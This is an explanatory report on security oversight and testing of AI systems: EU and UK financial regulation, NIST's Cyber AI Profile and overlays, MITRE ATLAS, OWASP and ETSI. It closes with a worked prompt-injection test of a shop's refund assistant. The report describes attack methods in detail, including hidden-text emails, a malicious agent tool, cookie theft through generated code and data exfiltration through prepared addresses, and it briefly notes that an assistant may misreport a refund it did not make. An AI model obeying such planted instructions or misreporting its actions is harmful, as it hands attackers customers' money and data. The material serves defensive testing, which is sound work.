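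The list has 19 companies, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft but not OpenAI or Anthropic, according to UA.News' *EU may extend financial oversight to AI companies*. Marc Andries, who directs the joint oversight, said AI companies were interested in joining and would probably meet the criteria. Patricia Dunne of the Central Bank of Ireland thought one would eventually be listed. Until then, the reply applies best to a bank whose model runs on a listed company's cloud. Even in that case, supervisors examine the provider's overall risk management, not the bank's assistant. The UK has a similar regime and published new designations on 13 July 2026, according to Mondaq's *Von Outsourcing zu Infrastruktur*.

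Supervisors also have limited power over the providers they oversee directly. They issue recommendations, which a provider can decline to follow if it explains why. As a last resort, national authorities can order banks to stop using the provider. That threat is weak where banks have no good alternative, which is the situation the oversight is meant to address. In October 2026 a Google Cloud failure disrupted financial firms across Europe for several hours, and in November a Microsoft outage lasted 24 hours. An order to leave such a provider quickly could do as much damage as the outages.

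Supervisors also rely on the registers to choose whom to supervise. If banks list the software supplier but not the laboratory that provides its model, supervisors will underestimate how many banks rely on that model.

A bank that cannot get the terms it needs can still limit what the assistant does. If the assistant answers only general questions and staff handle accounts and cards, a leak or an outage does far less harm. The function may then no longer count as critical, and the bank would need less from the supplier.

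### The UK's advice on patching faster

On 19 November 2026, the Bank of England, the PRA and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms treat customers and markets, published *Effective practices: cyber risk and resilience management relating to AI*. Financial News' *UK regulators warn AI is shrinking the time firms have* (2026) summarises their warning that advanced AI can let attackers exploit a vulnerability within hours or days, rather than the weeks or months they used to need.

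The regulators want firms to replace periodic patching with "exposure management", which means continuously looking for anything an attacker could use, including insecure settings. They advise starting with systems that outsiders can reach and working inwards. This would have caught Ray's missing login, which many scanners did not detect. The regulators also encourage automatic patching where feasible, particularly "hot patching", which does not interrupt the service. They allow firms to use AI to find weaknesses, but warn that it can give different results each time, so firms need to check what it finds.

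These practices are not binding and, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *UK Regulators Sharpen Expectations For Firms On Cyber Risk And Resilience* (2026), do not set supervisory expectations, so a bank cannot breach them. Two other documents have more force. The details of the reporting rules come from Mondaq's *Operational Resilience*.

| Document | Status | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
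| Effective practices on AI | Not binding; no formal consultation | Continuous exposure management and faster patching |
| Draft guidance on cyber risk | Consultation closes on 26 February 2027; creates no new rules | Reports to the board on unpatched vulnerabilities and supplier risks, among other things |
| Rules on reporting incidents and suppliers | Binding from 18 March 2027 | For PRA firms and larger FCA firms, a first report within 24 hours of deciding that an incident is reportable, or four hours for payment service providers |

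The draft guidance could matter more than its status suggests because, according to A&O Shearman, the regulators intend to use it when they supervise and enforce existing rules. Much like DORA, the guidance would also confirm that a firm and its senior managers remain accountable when they rely on suppliers.

In an earlier statement, *The Bank, FCA and HM Treasury joint statement on Frontier AI models* (May 2026), the Bank of England, FCA and HM Treasury asked for something close to DORA's tracking of libraries. They told firms that they should be able to identify, monitor and manage the outside applications, libraries and services in their networks. A footnote said the statement was not intended to introduce new expectations.

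In a survey by the Bank of England and the FCA, 64% of respondents said that frontier AI had increased management attention to vulnerability management and patching more than to any other area of cyber resilience. The figure does not show whether respondents now patch faster.

### Whether regulators should set deadlines

In early December 2026, Denis Beau, first deputy governor of the Bank of France, suggested that regulators go further and consider compulsory deadlines for installing security updates, because AI speeds up the discovery of vulnerabilities (Portfolio, *Léptek a hatóságok a történelmi léptékű támadások után*, 2026). A common deadline would stop banks from setting themselves longer ones.

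It could also cause outages. The Bank of England said in July that AI would probably require more frequent updates, which could themselves cause disruption, according to Cyprus Mail's *BoE warns of financial risks from AI-related tech bets* (2026). System failures accounted for about half of the major incidents reported under DORA in 2025, five times as many as cybersecurity incidents. The totals do not show how many of those failures came from updates, so they are not enough to determine how short a deadline should be.

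A deadline for banks would also not get the customer assistant's model fixed, because the bank has no update to install. The deadline would have to bind the laboratory or the cloud company that hosts the model. *European regulators warned financial firms face AI cyber crisis* (Clancy, 2026) reports that European authorities have heard calls to act on poor patching by large technology companies.

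## NIST's Cyber AI Profile and control overlays: planning a security programme

Many organisations that deploy AI have to plan their security work themselves, unlike banks, whose supervisors tell them what it should cover. NIST publishes voluntary guidance, the Cybersecurity Framework, which lists 106 results that a security programme should achieve. In December 2025 it released a draft supplement, the Cyber AI Profile, on how AI affects those results. NIST is also adapting its catalogue of specific security measures to AI systems. Both projects are unfinished, but deployers can already use parts of them.

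### What a profile is

The results in the Framework, which NIST calls outcomes, fall into six groups: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. The list is the same for a hospital and a satellite operator, so it does not show either where to start. A Community Profile adapts the list for organisations that share an industry or a technology. Slides from NIST (2025) describe the benefit as a common starting point, from which each organisation can explain where and why it does something different.

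Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025) wrote *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* for any organisation that uses AI, whether it builds or buys the technology. They assume that the organisation already has a security programme, and they consider each outcome in three "focus areas". Secure covers protecting the organisation's own AI systems, such as the insurer's claims assistant. Defend covers using AI for security work, such as sorting through thousands of alerts. Thwart covers attackers who use AI, for example to write convincing phishing emails or find flaws faster.

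Each outcome in the draft has a priority rating for each focus area. A 1 means high priority, to be addressed first, and a 2 means moderate priority. A 3 means "foundational", which Megas and colleagues distinguish from low priority, although in practice these outcomes come last. They call the ratings subjective and expect organisations to change them. Where they found that AI made no difference to an outcome, they wrote "standard cybersecurity practices apply".

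NIST has renamed the Profile's project page *Cyber SI Profile*, because an executive order of 29 September 2026 told US federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". NIST did not change documents it had already issued. In mid-November the page gave the project's status as "Reviewing Comments", and the latest draft it listed was from December 2025. A roadmap from NIST (2026) shows an initial public draft, a third workshop and possibly a second public draft before the final version.

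### Three outcomes for vulnerability management

Three of the 106 outcomes cover much of a deployer's work on vulnerabilities. The draft rates them as follows:

| Outcome, with its code in the Framework | Secure | Defend | Thwart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maintain inventories of software, services and systems (ID.AM-02) | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Identify, validate and record vulnerabilities (ID.RA-01) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
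| Understand, record and monitor the risks from suppliers (GV.SC-07) | 1 | 1 | 3 |

AI poses a particular problem for inventories because suppliers keep adding it to products an organisation already has. A document system bought years ago may have gained a chatbot in last month's update. Megas and colleagues mention this problem under Secure but recommend only standard practices. Their advice under Defend is more useful. They want the inventory to include models, agents, data and access keys, along with what each connects to and is allowed to do. The insurer should record the same details for its claims assistant, because the assistant's permissions determine how much damage an injected instruction can do.

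As evidence, the insurer could produce dated copies of its AI bill of materials and its suppliers' replies about which products now contain AI. NIST's *Discussion Essay* (2026) on the Profile's usability suggests 14 elements for such a bill, including the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), the collection of documents the system searches, and any outside AI services it calls. These three suit a hosted assistant better than a hash of the weights, which the insurer cannot compute.

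Identifying vulnerabilities is the only one of the three that gets a 1 in every column. AI brings new classes of weakness, such as adversarial inputs, which an organisation has to track alongside ordinary flaws. Attackers who use AI can also exploit ordinary flaws sooner, so the organisation has to work faster. A scanner's reports are good evidence for the ordinary flaws. For the AI weaknesses, the insurer could show its open record for prompt injection, with the dates and conditions of each test. An auditor could then pick an attack that researchers published in the last quarter and ask whether the insurer tried it, how many times, and what it changed in response. The number of attempts matters because the outcome requires someone to validate each vulnerability, and a tester who fails three times could easily dismiss an attack that works one time in twenty.

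Supplier risk also gets a 1 under Secure, but the draft again says that standard practices apply. Megas and colleagues reason that the method stays largely the same whether or not a product contains AI. That is true of checking a supplier's finances or patching record, but less convincing for a hosted model, whose behaviour can change without a new version number and whose customers may have no way to confirm a repair, as with EchoLeak. Under Defend, the draft recommends continuous monitoring of suppliers' models, datasets and connections. The insurer can monitor what passes between its systems and the supplier's, but not the supplier's datasets or model weights.

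The insurer would therefore get some of its evidence from the supplier, through notices of model changes and dated accounts of repairs, and some from repeating its own tests after each change. If the supplier refused to answer a question, the insurer should record in the file who at the company accepted the risk.

The rating for having a process to receive and respond to vulnerability reports (ID.RA-08) looks too low under Secure. It gets a 1 under Thwart but only a 3 under Secure, with no advice specific to AI. Yet Piao and colleagues found that many AI vendors offer no way to report a flaw.

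### From outcomes to controls

An outcome describes a result but not how to achieve it. For example, the insurer could identify vulnerabilities by running a scanner, hiring testers or studying its suppliers' reports. A control describes an action to take. NIST's catalogue of controls, SP 800-53, includes controls for scanning, penetration testing and access permissions. Many controls contain blanks for the organisation to fill in, such as how often to scan. The draft Profile links each outcome to the relevant controls, so a planner can start with "identify, validate and record vulnerabilities" and find the scanning control, RA-05.

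An overlay adapts the catalogue to a particular situation. It selects the controls that matter there, suggests values for the blanks and explains how to apply them. In January 2026 NIST (2026) published an annotated outline of its first overlay for AI, which covers predictive models. The outline uses two examples, a model that forecasts when machines will break down and one that screens job applicants. It changes RA-05 like this:

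| | SP 800-53 | Draft overlay for predictive AI |
|---|---|---|
| When to scan | At a frequency the organisation chooses, or at random under a process it defines | At deployment, after significant changes to the model or its data pipeline, and at intervals based on a risk assessment |
| What to consider | The system and the applications on it | Also machine-learning frameworks, specialised libraries that change often, and model files |

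Suppose the retailer scans on the first of each month, and the provider of its recruitment system retrains the model on the second. Under the original control, the new model might go unchecked for four weeks. Under the overlay, the retailer would check it straight away, provided it was told about the retraining. Knowing what to check is harder. NIST advises organisations to consider how to adapt their existing tools to model files, but it names no test that would find a backdoor in the weights.

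Other controls leave organisations less to work out for themselves. For least privilege (AC-06), NIST suggests giving each training pipeline, model service and monitoring agent its own identity instead of a shared account, and limiting each to the data and computing resources it needs. The insurer could apply that to its claims assistant today. For impact analysis (CM-04), NIST warns that a minor configuration change can significantly alter a model's behaviour, so the review before a change has to cover the model's behaviour as well as the software.

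NIST would need to rewrite one passage of the outline before reusing it for language models. Under a control on detecting unauthorised commands, the outline recommends inspecting incoming data for system-level commands, much as security tools look for SQL injection. This can work for operating-system commands, which have a known form, but an instruction to a language model can take any wording.

NIST plans an overview and four overlays:

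| Volume | Subject |
|---|---|
| IR 8605 | Overview and method |
| IR 8605A | Using and fine-tuning predictive AI |
| IR 8605B | Adapting and using generative AI |
| IR 8605C | Controls for AI developers |
| IR 8605D | Using AI agents, singly or in groups |

NIST intended to release the first two volumes as public drafts by June 2026 and to finish the series in 2027 if it had the resources. The project's page, now titled *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, still offered only the January outline when NIST updated it on 20 October. The order of publication is inconvenient for many deployers. The insurer's claims assistant, for example, is a generative system that uses tools, so the third and fifth volumes on the list would help the insurer most.

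The overlays are also meant for organisations that have already put in place the catalogue's "moderate" baseline, a standard set of controls for systems whose failure would do serious harm. Some of the controls in the AI outline add to that baseline. NIST has asked for other ways to decide what it can assume is already in place, and small companies have the most reason to reply.

### The AI Risk Management Framework

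NIST covers the general risks of AI in a separate framework, the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), which deals with responsible use, including fairness and safety, and refers readers to the Cybersecurity Framework for security. The insurer might use the AI RMF to decide whether a model should help with claims at all, then use the Cyber AI Profile to plan the assistant's security and the overlays to choose specific measures. NIST was revising the AI RMF in December 2025, as the government's AI Action Plan required.

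### What critics asked for, and how NIST responded

NIST held a workshop on the draft Profile in January 2026 and received more than 1,400 comments there and during the consultation. Participants supported the project. According to NIST, they asked it to avoid guidelines so specific that they would soon go out of date, but they also wanted use cases, illustrative examples and practical help with implementation, especially for smaller organisations. These requests are hard to combine. *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2026) lists both the Profile's stability over time and the demand for specific, risk-based guidance among the main themes.

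Having two publications partly resolves this, because NIST can keep the Profile general and put the detail in the overlays. But a small organisation then has two long documents to read, and the Profile's tables alone fill more than 70 pages. Participants asked for a version they could filter, and NIST proposes to publish a spreadsheet with the final text, so that a company with no AI security tools could hide the Defend column. The spreadsheet would make the material easier to search, but the company would still have to decide which of the remaining outcomes it has the resources to work on.

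The priority ratings were meant to help with that decision, but NIST now prefers to remove them. NIST's *Discussion Essay* (2026) for an April working session gives several reasons. Commenters found the ratings unclear, and priorities differ between organisations such as a hospital and a shop. An organisation using two profiles could find the same outcome ranked differently in each. A security manager might also struggle to get funding for an outcome the Profile had rated 3, even if it was critical for that organisation.

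These objections to the ratings are fair, but without the ratings a small deployer has an unranked list. NIST also considered indicating how much AI changes ordinary practice for each outcome, which would have kept some of the benefit. Identifying vulnerabilities would presumably have scored high, and maintaining a hardware inventory low. A team with a working security programme could then have started with the outcomes where its existing methods fall short. Until NIST publishes another draft, deployers can still use the December ratings as a first guess.

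Commenters also feared that the phrase "standard cybersecurity practices apply" could seem to add a parallel or even conflicting set of expectations in industries that already have security regulations. NIST prefers to replace it with "No AI-specific cybersecurity program considerations were identified". This is clearer because it gives the drafters' finding without implying a standard that everyone should meet. The new wording does not map the Profile onto laws such as DORA, so a bank would still have to work out which evidence satisfies both.

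The biggest gap was AI agents. Some commenters wanted a separate section on them. NIST's *Discussion Essay* (2026) for the May session on technical content prefers to add advice on agents only to the outcomes where they make a real difference. NIST argues that a separate section would be harder to apply alongside the rest, and that mentioning agents everywhere would give them too much weight. The essay's examples are more concrete than most of the December draft:

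- list every tool, connector and outside service an agent can use, and the actions each allows;
- treat all outside content as untrusted, and put a check in front of sensitive actions;
- log the retrieved content, tool calls and approvals behind each action;
- prepare a response plan for prompt injection, including a way to disable an agent's identity quickly;
- test that the repair worked before giving the agent its access back.

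The insurer could adopt this list without waiting for the next draft. The first item would be new work for most organisations, since few in the Cloud Security Alliance's survey kept a current inventory of their agents, let alone of the agents' tools.

Many commenters also asked who should be responsible for what. NIST proposes listing the responsible roles beside each outcome: developers, deployers, governance staff and end users. In the Profile, deployers are the people who put a system into operation, including software integrators. So the firm that built the insurer's assistant could count as a deployer in the Profile and as a provider under the EU AI Act. A contract that refers to both documents should define "deployer".

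### How voluntary guidance becomes expected

NIST cannot penalise anyone for ignoring the Profile. But the law firm Crowell & Moring predicts in *NIST Releases Draft Framework for AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment* that the Profile could become a de facto benchmark that regulators, federal agencies and plaintiffs use to judge whether an organisation took enough care over AI security.

Contracts are the most direct way to make the Profile binding. If a hospital buys an AI system under a contract that requires the supplier to follow the Profile, the supplier has a legal duty to the hospital, though not to NIST. A promise to "align with the Cyber AI Profile" is hard to enforce, because the Profile's outcomes don't specify a method and almost any effort could count as alignment. A promise to address all "priority 1" outcomes would become meaningless if NIST removed the ratings. The hospital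 would do better to name the version of the Profile in the contract and list its few essential requirements, such as a test after every model change, as separate duties.

Regulators can give guidance force without making it a rule. When a law requires "appropriate" or "reasonable" security, officials have to decide what that means, and a published list from a respected agency is convenient to consult. The UK's financial regulators plan to use their own draft guidance similarly when they enforce existing rules. An organisation under investigation could then have to explain why it had no inventory of its AI agents, although no law specifically required one.

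A person suing for negligence generally has to show that the organisation owed them a duty, failed to take reasonable care, and caused them harm as a result. The Profile could be used as evidence of a failure to take reasonable care. Suppose a hidden instruction makes the claims assistant send a customer's medical file to a stranger. The customer's lawyer could point out that NIST told organisations in its 2025 draft to identify and record weaknesses of this kind, and ask to see the insurer's record. A court would not have to treat the draft as the standard of care, especially while it is unfinished. The customer would also have to show that keeping such a record would have made a difference.

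An organisation that departs from the Profile can defend its decision much more easily if it wrote down its reasons at the time. For example, it might record that it tests an assistant for prompt injection once a year because it disconnected the assistant from outside email.

None of this shows that following the Profile makes organisations safer. The final version does not exist yet, so nobody can have measured its effect, and Megas and colleagues drew on published literature, expert opinion and working sessions rather than a comparison of breach rates. Such a comparison would be difficult because organisations that adopt a framework early probably have larger security teams, so they might suffer fewer breaches anyway. A fair study would have to match them with similar organisations that did not adopt it, and count harm the same way for both.

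The evidence is better for some individual measures, particularly filters written in ordinary code that check an assistant's output. A team short of time should therefore restrict what its assistant can send out before completing another part of the Profile.

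## MITRE ATLAS, OWASP and ETSI EN 304 223: testing one system and deciding what to fix

NIST's Profile helps an organisation plan its security work as a whole, but someone still has to test each AI system and decide what to do about the results. MITRE's ATLAS catalogue lists attacks to try. The security non-profit OWASP publishes lists of common weaknesses in AI applications and AIVSS, a draft method for scoring their severity. The European standard ETSI EN 304 223 sets basic security requirements for those who build and run AI systems. An assessor can use all four on one system, but must decide how often to repeat each test and how many successful attacks are too many.

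### Attacks to try: MITRE ATLAS

MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) divides attacks into tactics, which are the attacker's aims, and techniques, which are ways of achieving them. The July 2026 release has 16 tactics, 14 of which correspond to tactics in ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer systems. The other two cover getting access to a model and preparing an attack on it, for example by training a similar model to practise on.

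Indirect prompt injection (AML.T0051.001) uses malicious text that reaches a model through a separate source, such as a database or website, and may be hidden from the user. Its entry applies to generative AI and agents and lists the technique's maturity as "Demonstrated".

MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025) defines maturity as the level of evidence that a technique works. "Feasible" techniques have worked in research, "Demonstrated" ones have worked on a realistic system, and attackers have used "Realized" ones in real incidents. These ratings are a poor guide to how likely an attack is. In the July release, taking over a machine with a harmful model file was still rated only "Feasible", although Ali and Case had found such a file on Hugging Face.

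Most of the catalogue's recent evidence comes from researchers. Of the last 20 case studies in that release, 17 are exercises, including EchoLeak, and three are incidents. In one incident, someone published an agent tool under the name of the email company Postmark. Once the tool had more than 1,000 downloads a week, they released a new version that secretly copied them in on every email it sent.

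ATLAS had 112 techniques and sub-techniques in September 2025 and about 170 by May 2026, according to CyberDefenders' *MITRE ATLAS*. MITRE now updates it monthly, so assessors should name the release they used. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, also describe scripts that imitate attacks, starting with prompt injection against organisations' chatbots. MITRE planned to publish an initial version of the scripts.

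### Weaknesses to look for: OWASP's lists

OWASP's 2025 list for applications built on language models has ten entries. The first, *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*, includes a scenario in which an attacker tells a customer support chatbot to ignore its guidelines, search private data and send emails. OWASP advises testers to treat the model as an untrusted user and check whether the access controls around it still work. Another entry, "excessive agency", covers systems that have more permissions or independence than they need.

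A separate OWASP list covers the risks of agents, including an attacker misusing an agent's tools. A development team new to the subject may find it easier to start with these short lists than with ATLAS, which is better for working out the steps of an attack.

OWASP's scoring project released version 0.8 of AIVSS on 19 March 2026 (Huang, 2026, *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*). AIVSS starts from a CVSS score and adjusts it for what an AI agent can do.

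### Requirements to meet: ETSI EN 304 223

ETSI is a European standards body for telecommunications and digital technology. Its standard builds on the UK government's voluntary code of practice for AI security and on guidelines from the British and American cyber agencies, according to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*. ETSI (2025) first issued the requirements as a technical specification in April 2025, with 13 principles that expand into 72 detailed ones. It adopted the full European standard that December.

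The current version of ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems*, 2.1.1 (2025), arranges the 13 principles in five phases, from design to disposal. Each principle has numbered provisions, in which "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. For example, if an AI system interacts with other systems or data, provision 5.1.2-6 requires its developers and operators to assess the risk of the permissions they give it and to grant only those it needs to function.

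ETSI EN 304 223 calls an organisation that runs an AI system a "system operator". Such an organisation is often a deployer under the EU AI Act. A company that builds and runs an assistant is both a developer and a system operator, and has to meet the provisions for both.

EN 304 223 requires operators to test a system before deploying it, but it does not set a pass mark. It is separate from prEN 18282, the draft cybersecurity standard for the AI Act.

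### An assistant that can issue refunds

Suppose an online furniture shop has built a support assistant on an AI laboratory's hosted model. The assistant reads customers' emails, searches the shop's internal documents, writes replies and can refund any order in full. Before launch, the shop lists the assistant's parts and matches them to techniques in ATLAS:

| Component | Who can influence it | Technique to test |
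|---|---|---|
| Incoming emails | Anyone with an email address | Indirect prompt injection (AML.T0051.001) |
| Document search, covering the shop's policies and past support tickets | Staff, and customers whose words appear in the tickets | Planting text for the system to retrieve later (AML.T0070) |
| Hosted model, with access to order records | The laboratory, and whoever writes its input | Leaking sensitive data (AML.T0057) |
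| Refund tool | The shop's developers | Making an agent use its tools for the attacker (AML.T0053) |
| Screen where staff read the assistant's replies | The shop's developers | Stealing a login cookie (AML.T0113) |

The last row comes from an ATLAS case study of Lenovo's support chatbot. Researchers got the chatbot to write a reply containing web code, which stayed in the chat history. When a human support agent opened the chat, the code ran in the agent's browser and sent the researchers the cookie that kept the agent logged in. A shop that tested only what customers see would miss this flaw.

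The shop also needs to scan its libraries and check its email connector, which is ordinary vulnerability management. The shop leaves out techniques such as copying the model, because the laboratory can better prevent that.

### Two hundred emails

The shop tests a copy of the assistant with invented customers and a payment system that moves no money. For the refund test, the tester writes 20 emails about orders that don't qualify for a refund. Each contains a differently worded instruction to pay the refund anyway. Some instructions are hidden in white text, and some are written as if they came from a manager. A few are spread over two emails, because in another ATLAS case study a planted instruction took effect only when the user later replied with something like "Thanks".

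The tester sends each email ten times, in a new conversation each time, because the model may respond differently to the same text. An attempt counts as a success only if the refund tool's log shows a payment, because the assistant might write "I have refunded your order" without issuing a refund, or issue one without mentioning it. The tester also sends 200 similar emails without the planted instructions to see how often the assistant makes the same mistake anyway.

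The shop tests data leaks and planted text in the same way. The results are:

| Test | Successes | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Get a refund that is not due | 6 of 200 | 1.4% to 6.4% |
| Use text in an old ticket to change a reply to another customer | 2 of 200 | 0.3% to 3.6% |
| Obtain another customer's details | 0 of 200 | 0% to 1.9% |
| Refund errors without an attack | 0 of 200 | 0% to 1.9% |

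The staff screen needs only a few tests, because its code either displays web code as harmless text or runs it. Here it passes.

The intervals show how far luck could have affected the results. They use Wilson's formula, which works better than simpler methods when successes are rare:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For the refund test, p is the observed success rate (0.03), n is the number of attempts (200), and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The formula gives 0.0389 ± 0.0250, or 1.4% to 6.4%. The third row shows why an attack that failed in all 200 attempts could still succeed.

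An attacker can keep sending emails, so the overall risk is higher than the 3% success rate for a single attempt. If each attempt has an independent 3% chance, the chance of at least one success in 50 emails is 1 − 0.97⁵⁰, or 78%. At the two ends of the interval, that chance is about 50% and 96%.

The attempts are not fully independent, though, because the tester used only 20 wordings, so the overall 3% depends heavily on which wordings the tester chose. Suppose five of the six successes came from one email, which claimed that the warehouse had already approved the refund. That email worked in five of ten attempts, so an attacker who found it would need about two tries on average. The shop should test that email perhaps another 100 times and report its success rate separately.

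### Scoring the refund flaw

The shop's two assessors score the refund flaw under CVSS version 3.1. They agree that an attacker can exploit it over the network, without an account on the shop's systems or any action by staff, and that it does not affect confidentiality or availability. Both rate the scope as unchanged, but they disagree about the other two metrics.

The first assessor rates attack complexity as high, because the attacker cannot control whether the model follows the instructions, and the loss of integrity as low, judging that a few wrong refunds would not seriously harm the shop. The impact is 6.42 × 0.22 = 1.41, and the exploitability is 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.44 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 2.22. They add up to 3.63, which rounds up to 3.7.

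The second assessor points out that sending another email costs nothing, and that the tool can refund a €2,000 sofa. With low complexity and a high loss of integrity, the score is 7.5. The possible results are:

| | Low loss of integrity | High loss of integrity |
|---|---|---|
| High attack complexity | 3.7 | 5.9 |
| Low attack complexity | 5.3 | 7.5 |

Version 4.0 settles the first disagreement because its "attack requirements" metric covers attacks that may need more than one attempt. With that metric set to "present" and a low loss of integrity, the base score is 6.3. Version 4.0 starts from a table of expert-ranked scores instead of multiplying constants, so there is no similar calculation to show.

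AIVSS takes the version 4.0 base score as one of four inputs, according to the security company Spektion. For the refund flaw, the shop could record them like this:

| AIVSS input | What the shop knows before making changes |
|---|---|
| CVSS 4.0 base score | 6.3 |
| Agentic AI risk score | The assistant reads strangers' text and pays refunds without asking anyone, which should raise the score |
| Threat multiplier | Researchers have demonstrated similar attacks; the shop knows of none against its own system |
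| Mitigation factor | The only safeguard is a line in the assistant's instructions telling it to follow the refund policy |

The scorer then combines the inputs using version 0.8's weights. The AIVSS result can differ from 6.3 because, unlike a CVSS base score, it reflects how independently the assistant acts and what protections the shop has. If the shop required approval for every refund, the result should fall.

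Spektion says AIVSS starts from the base score of a published CVE. The shop's finding has no CVE identifier, so the assessors have to supply the base score themselves, and their disagreement about integrity carries over into the AIVSS result. AIVSS is still a draft, so the shop should keep the four inputs and the version number along with the total so that it can recalculate the score if the weights change.

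Neither score is enough to decide what to do. A team that investigated only flaws with a score of 7.0 or higher would ignore this one under most of the ratings above, even though the assistant could give away a sofa.

### What to change

The shop has six options for the refund flaw, and it can combine them:

| Option | What it would involve | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the weakness | Train or instruct the model to resist planted instructions | Improve the instructions, but don't rely on them |
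| Limit permissions | Have ordinary code check every refund before paying it | Yes, before launch |
| Add approval | Have staff approve refunds that the code cannot check | Yes, above €40 |
| Monitor | Log every refund and look for unusual patterns | Yes, every weekday |
| Accept the risk | Launch with the remaining weakness | Yes, for three months, once the limits work |
| Withdraw the feature | Disconnect the refund tool | Yes, until the limits work |

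The shop cannot fully fix the weakness in the model, but the code that checks refunds can be much more reliable. The code confirms that the order exists, that the shop hasn't already refunded it and that the warehouse has recorded the goods as returned. It pays only to the card the customer used. An email claiming that the warehouse has approved a refund has no effect, because the code reads the warehouse's own record.

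Some refunds have no such record. If a table arrives with a scratch, the shop may refund part of the price and let the customer keep the table. The assistant can pay up to €40 for damage on its own, and up to €500 a day across all customers. Staff approve anything above either limit. ATLAS similarly recommends more human approval for actions with more serious consequences, which also keeps the number of approval requests manageable.

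Staff should see the order record and the customer's original email when they approve a refund. If they saw only the assistant's summary, a planted instruction could mislead them too. ETSI requires organisations that rely on human oversight to verify that it works, so the shop could put ten invented requests in the approval queue and count the ones that staff wrongly approve.

The two successful attacks that used planted text have a simpler fix. The shop removes customers' emails from the searchable tickets and keeps only the answers that staff wrote. The assistant may become a little less helpful with unusual questions, but customers can no longer plant text in the tickets directly. The shop still has to check that staff haven't quoted a planted instruction in their answers.

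ETSI lets operators consider the cost of a control and their own risk tolerance. The shop can therefore accept a few false damage claims because they are cheaper than having staff review every €15 refund. A manufacturer under the Cyber Resilience Act could not use cost or its own risk tolerance to justify a remaining risk.

### The record, and when to test again

The shop writes down its decision so that the next assessor can check it:

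| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Finding | A planted instruction in an email can make the assistant issue a refund that is not due |
| Evidence | 6 of 200 attempts on 1 December 2026; 20 wordings, ten attempts each; model version and ATLAS release recorded |
| Severity | CVSS 4.0 base score 6.3; AIVSS 0.8 inputs attached |
| Owner | Head of customer service, who can disconnect the refund tool |
| Deadline | Refund tool off today; code checks and approval working by 18 December |
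| Residual risk | False damage claims of up to €40 each and €500 a day in total |
| Accepted by | Finance director, until 18 March 2027 |
| Retest | After any event listed below, and at least every three months |

With the daily limit, the worst loss from automatic damage refunds is an estimated €2,000, the price of one sofa. An attack that begins after Friday morning's check could take €500 a day from Friday to Sunday, and another €500 early on Monday before anyone looks at the log.

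The shop chose its own deadline. CISA's SSVC-based table, which binds US federal agencies, would probably have set a deadline of 14 or 60 days. The shop can wait until 18 December because it has already disconnected the tool.

These events should lead to a new test:

- the laboratory changes the model, or the shop moves to another one;
- a developer changes the assistant's instructions, the refund code or the limits;
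- the assistant gets a new tool or starts searching a new set of documents;
- someone reports a suspicious refund, or MITRE publishes a relevant new technique.

ETSI supports the first of these by requiring organisations to rerun their own evaluations on released models they intend to use. It also recommends that developers treat a major update as a new version and help operators assess changes, for example by giving them early access. The shop should ask the laboratory for a fixed model version and advance notice of any change.

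If the laboratory won't promise notice, the shop could run a small test every day, but the test has to be sensitive enough to detect a change. If an attack works 3% of the time, 20 attempts will all fail more than half the time (0.97²⁰ = 54%). Ten attempts with the email that worked half the time would be more useful, because at least one would almost always succeed unless something had changed.

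Small changes in the full test are also hard to interpret. If a new model let through 12 of 200 attacks instead of six, chance could easily explain the difference. The shop should run more attempts before concluding that the new model is worse.

### Whether another assessor would agree

There is little evidence on how closely two teams assessing the same AI system would agree. Microsoft and the NVD scored EchoLeak differently, and Claude's severity ratings differed from those of software maintainers, so teams may disagree even about the severity of a known flaw. Two teams assessing the shop's assistant could also choose different attacks, and one might never try the email about the warehouse.

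A shared catalogue should reduce such differences, but it can also lead every team to miss the same threats. *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems* (Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues, 2025) lists 93 threats: 26 from ATLAS, 12 from the AI Incident Database and 55 from research papers. It identifies several that ATLAS did not cover, including ways to steal models through commercial services. ATLAS has grown considerably since then, so it may now cover some of them.

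ETSI has a companion document, TS 104 216, on checking systems against its standard. It could help assessors agree on whether a required log or policy exists, which is easier than agreeing on whether the attacks in a test were strong enough.

It is also unclear whether assessments predict incidents. The AI Incident Database had 1,366 distinct incidents by March 2026, according to Krawczyk and colleagues, but its contributors often leave out optional details such as the cause of the failure. The total also doesn't show how many similar systems had no incident, or how any of them had done in tests. A proper study would have several teams independently assess the same assistants, then track those assistants for a year or more and compare the teams' ratings with the attacks that succeeded. Until someone does this, the shop can't use its assistant's 3% result from one test to forecast losses.

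### Attackers who adapt

A stronger objection to the shop's test is that real attackers will not limit themselves to 20 prewritten emails. *The Attacker Moves Second* showed that defences that resist fixed attacks can do badly against software that keeps searching for wording that works.

ATLAS includes an attack that researchers adapted to a new defence. OpenAI had stopped ChatGPT from building web addresses that could carry stolen data. Researchers at the security company Radware then gave ChatGPT a list of ready-made addresses, one for each character, and had it open them in the order that spelled out the data. A tester who only repeated the older attack would have concluded that the defence worked.

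The shop should still keep the fixed set of emails so that it can compare one version of the assistant with the next against the same attacks. As ETSI recommends, it should also hire an independent tester, who can change the attacks after seeing how the assistant responds. The tester's report should state how many attempts the tester made and how much time they had, since a more persistent attacker might do better. The shop should then add any new wording that works to the fixed set.

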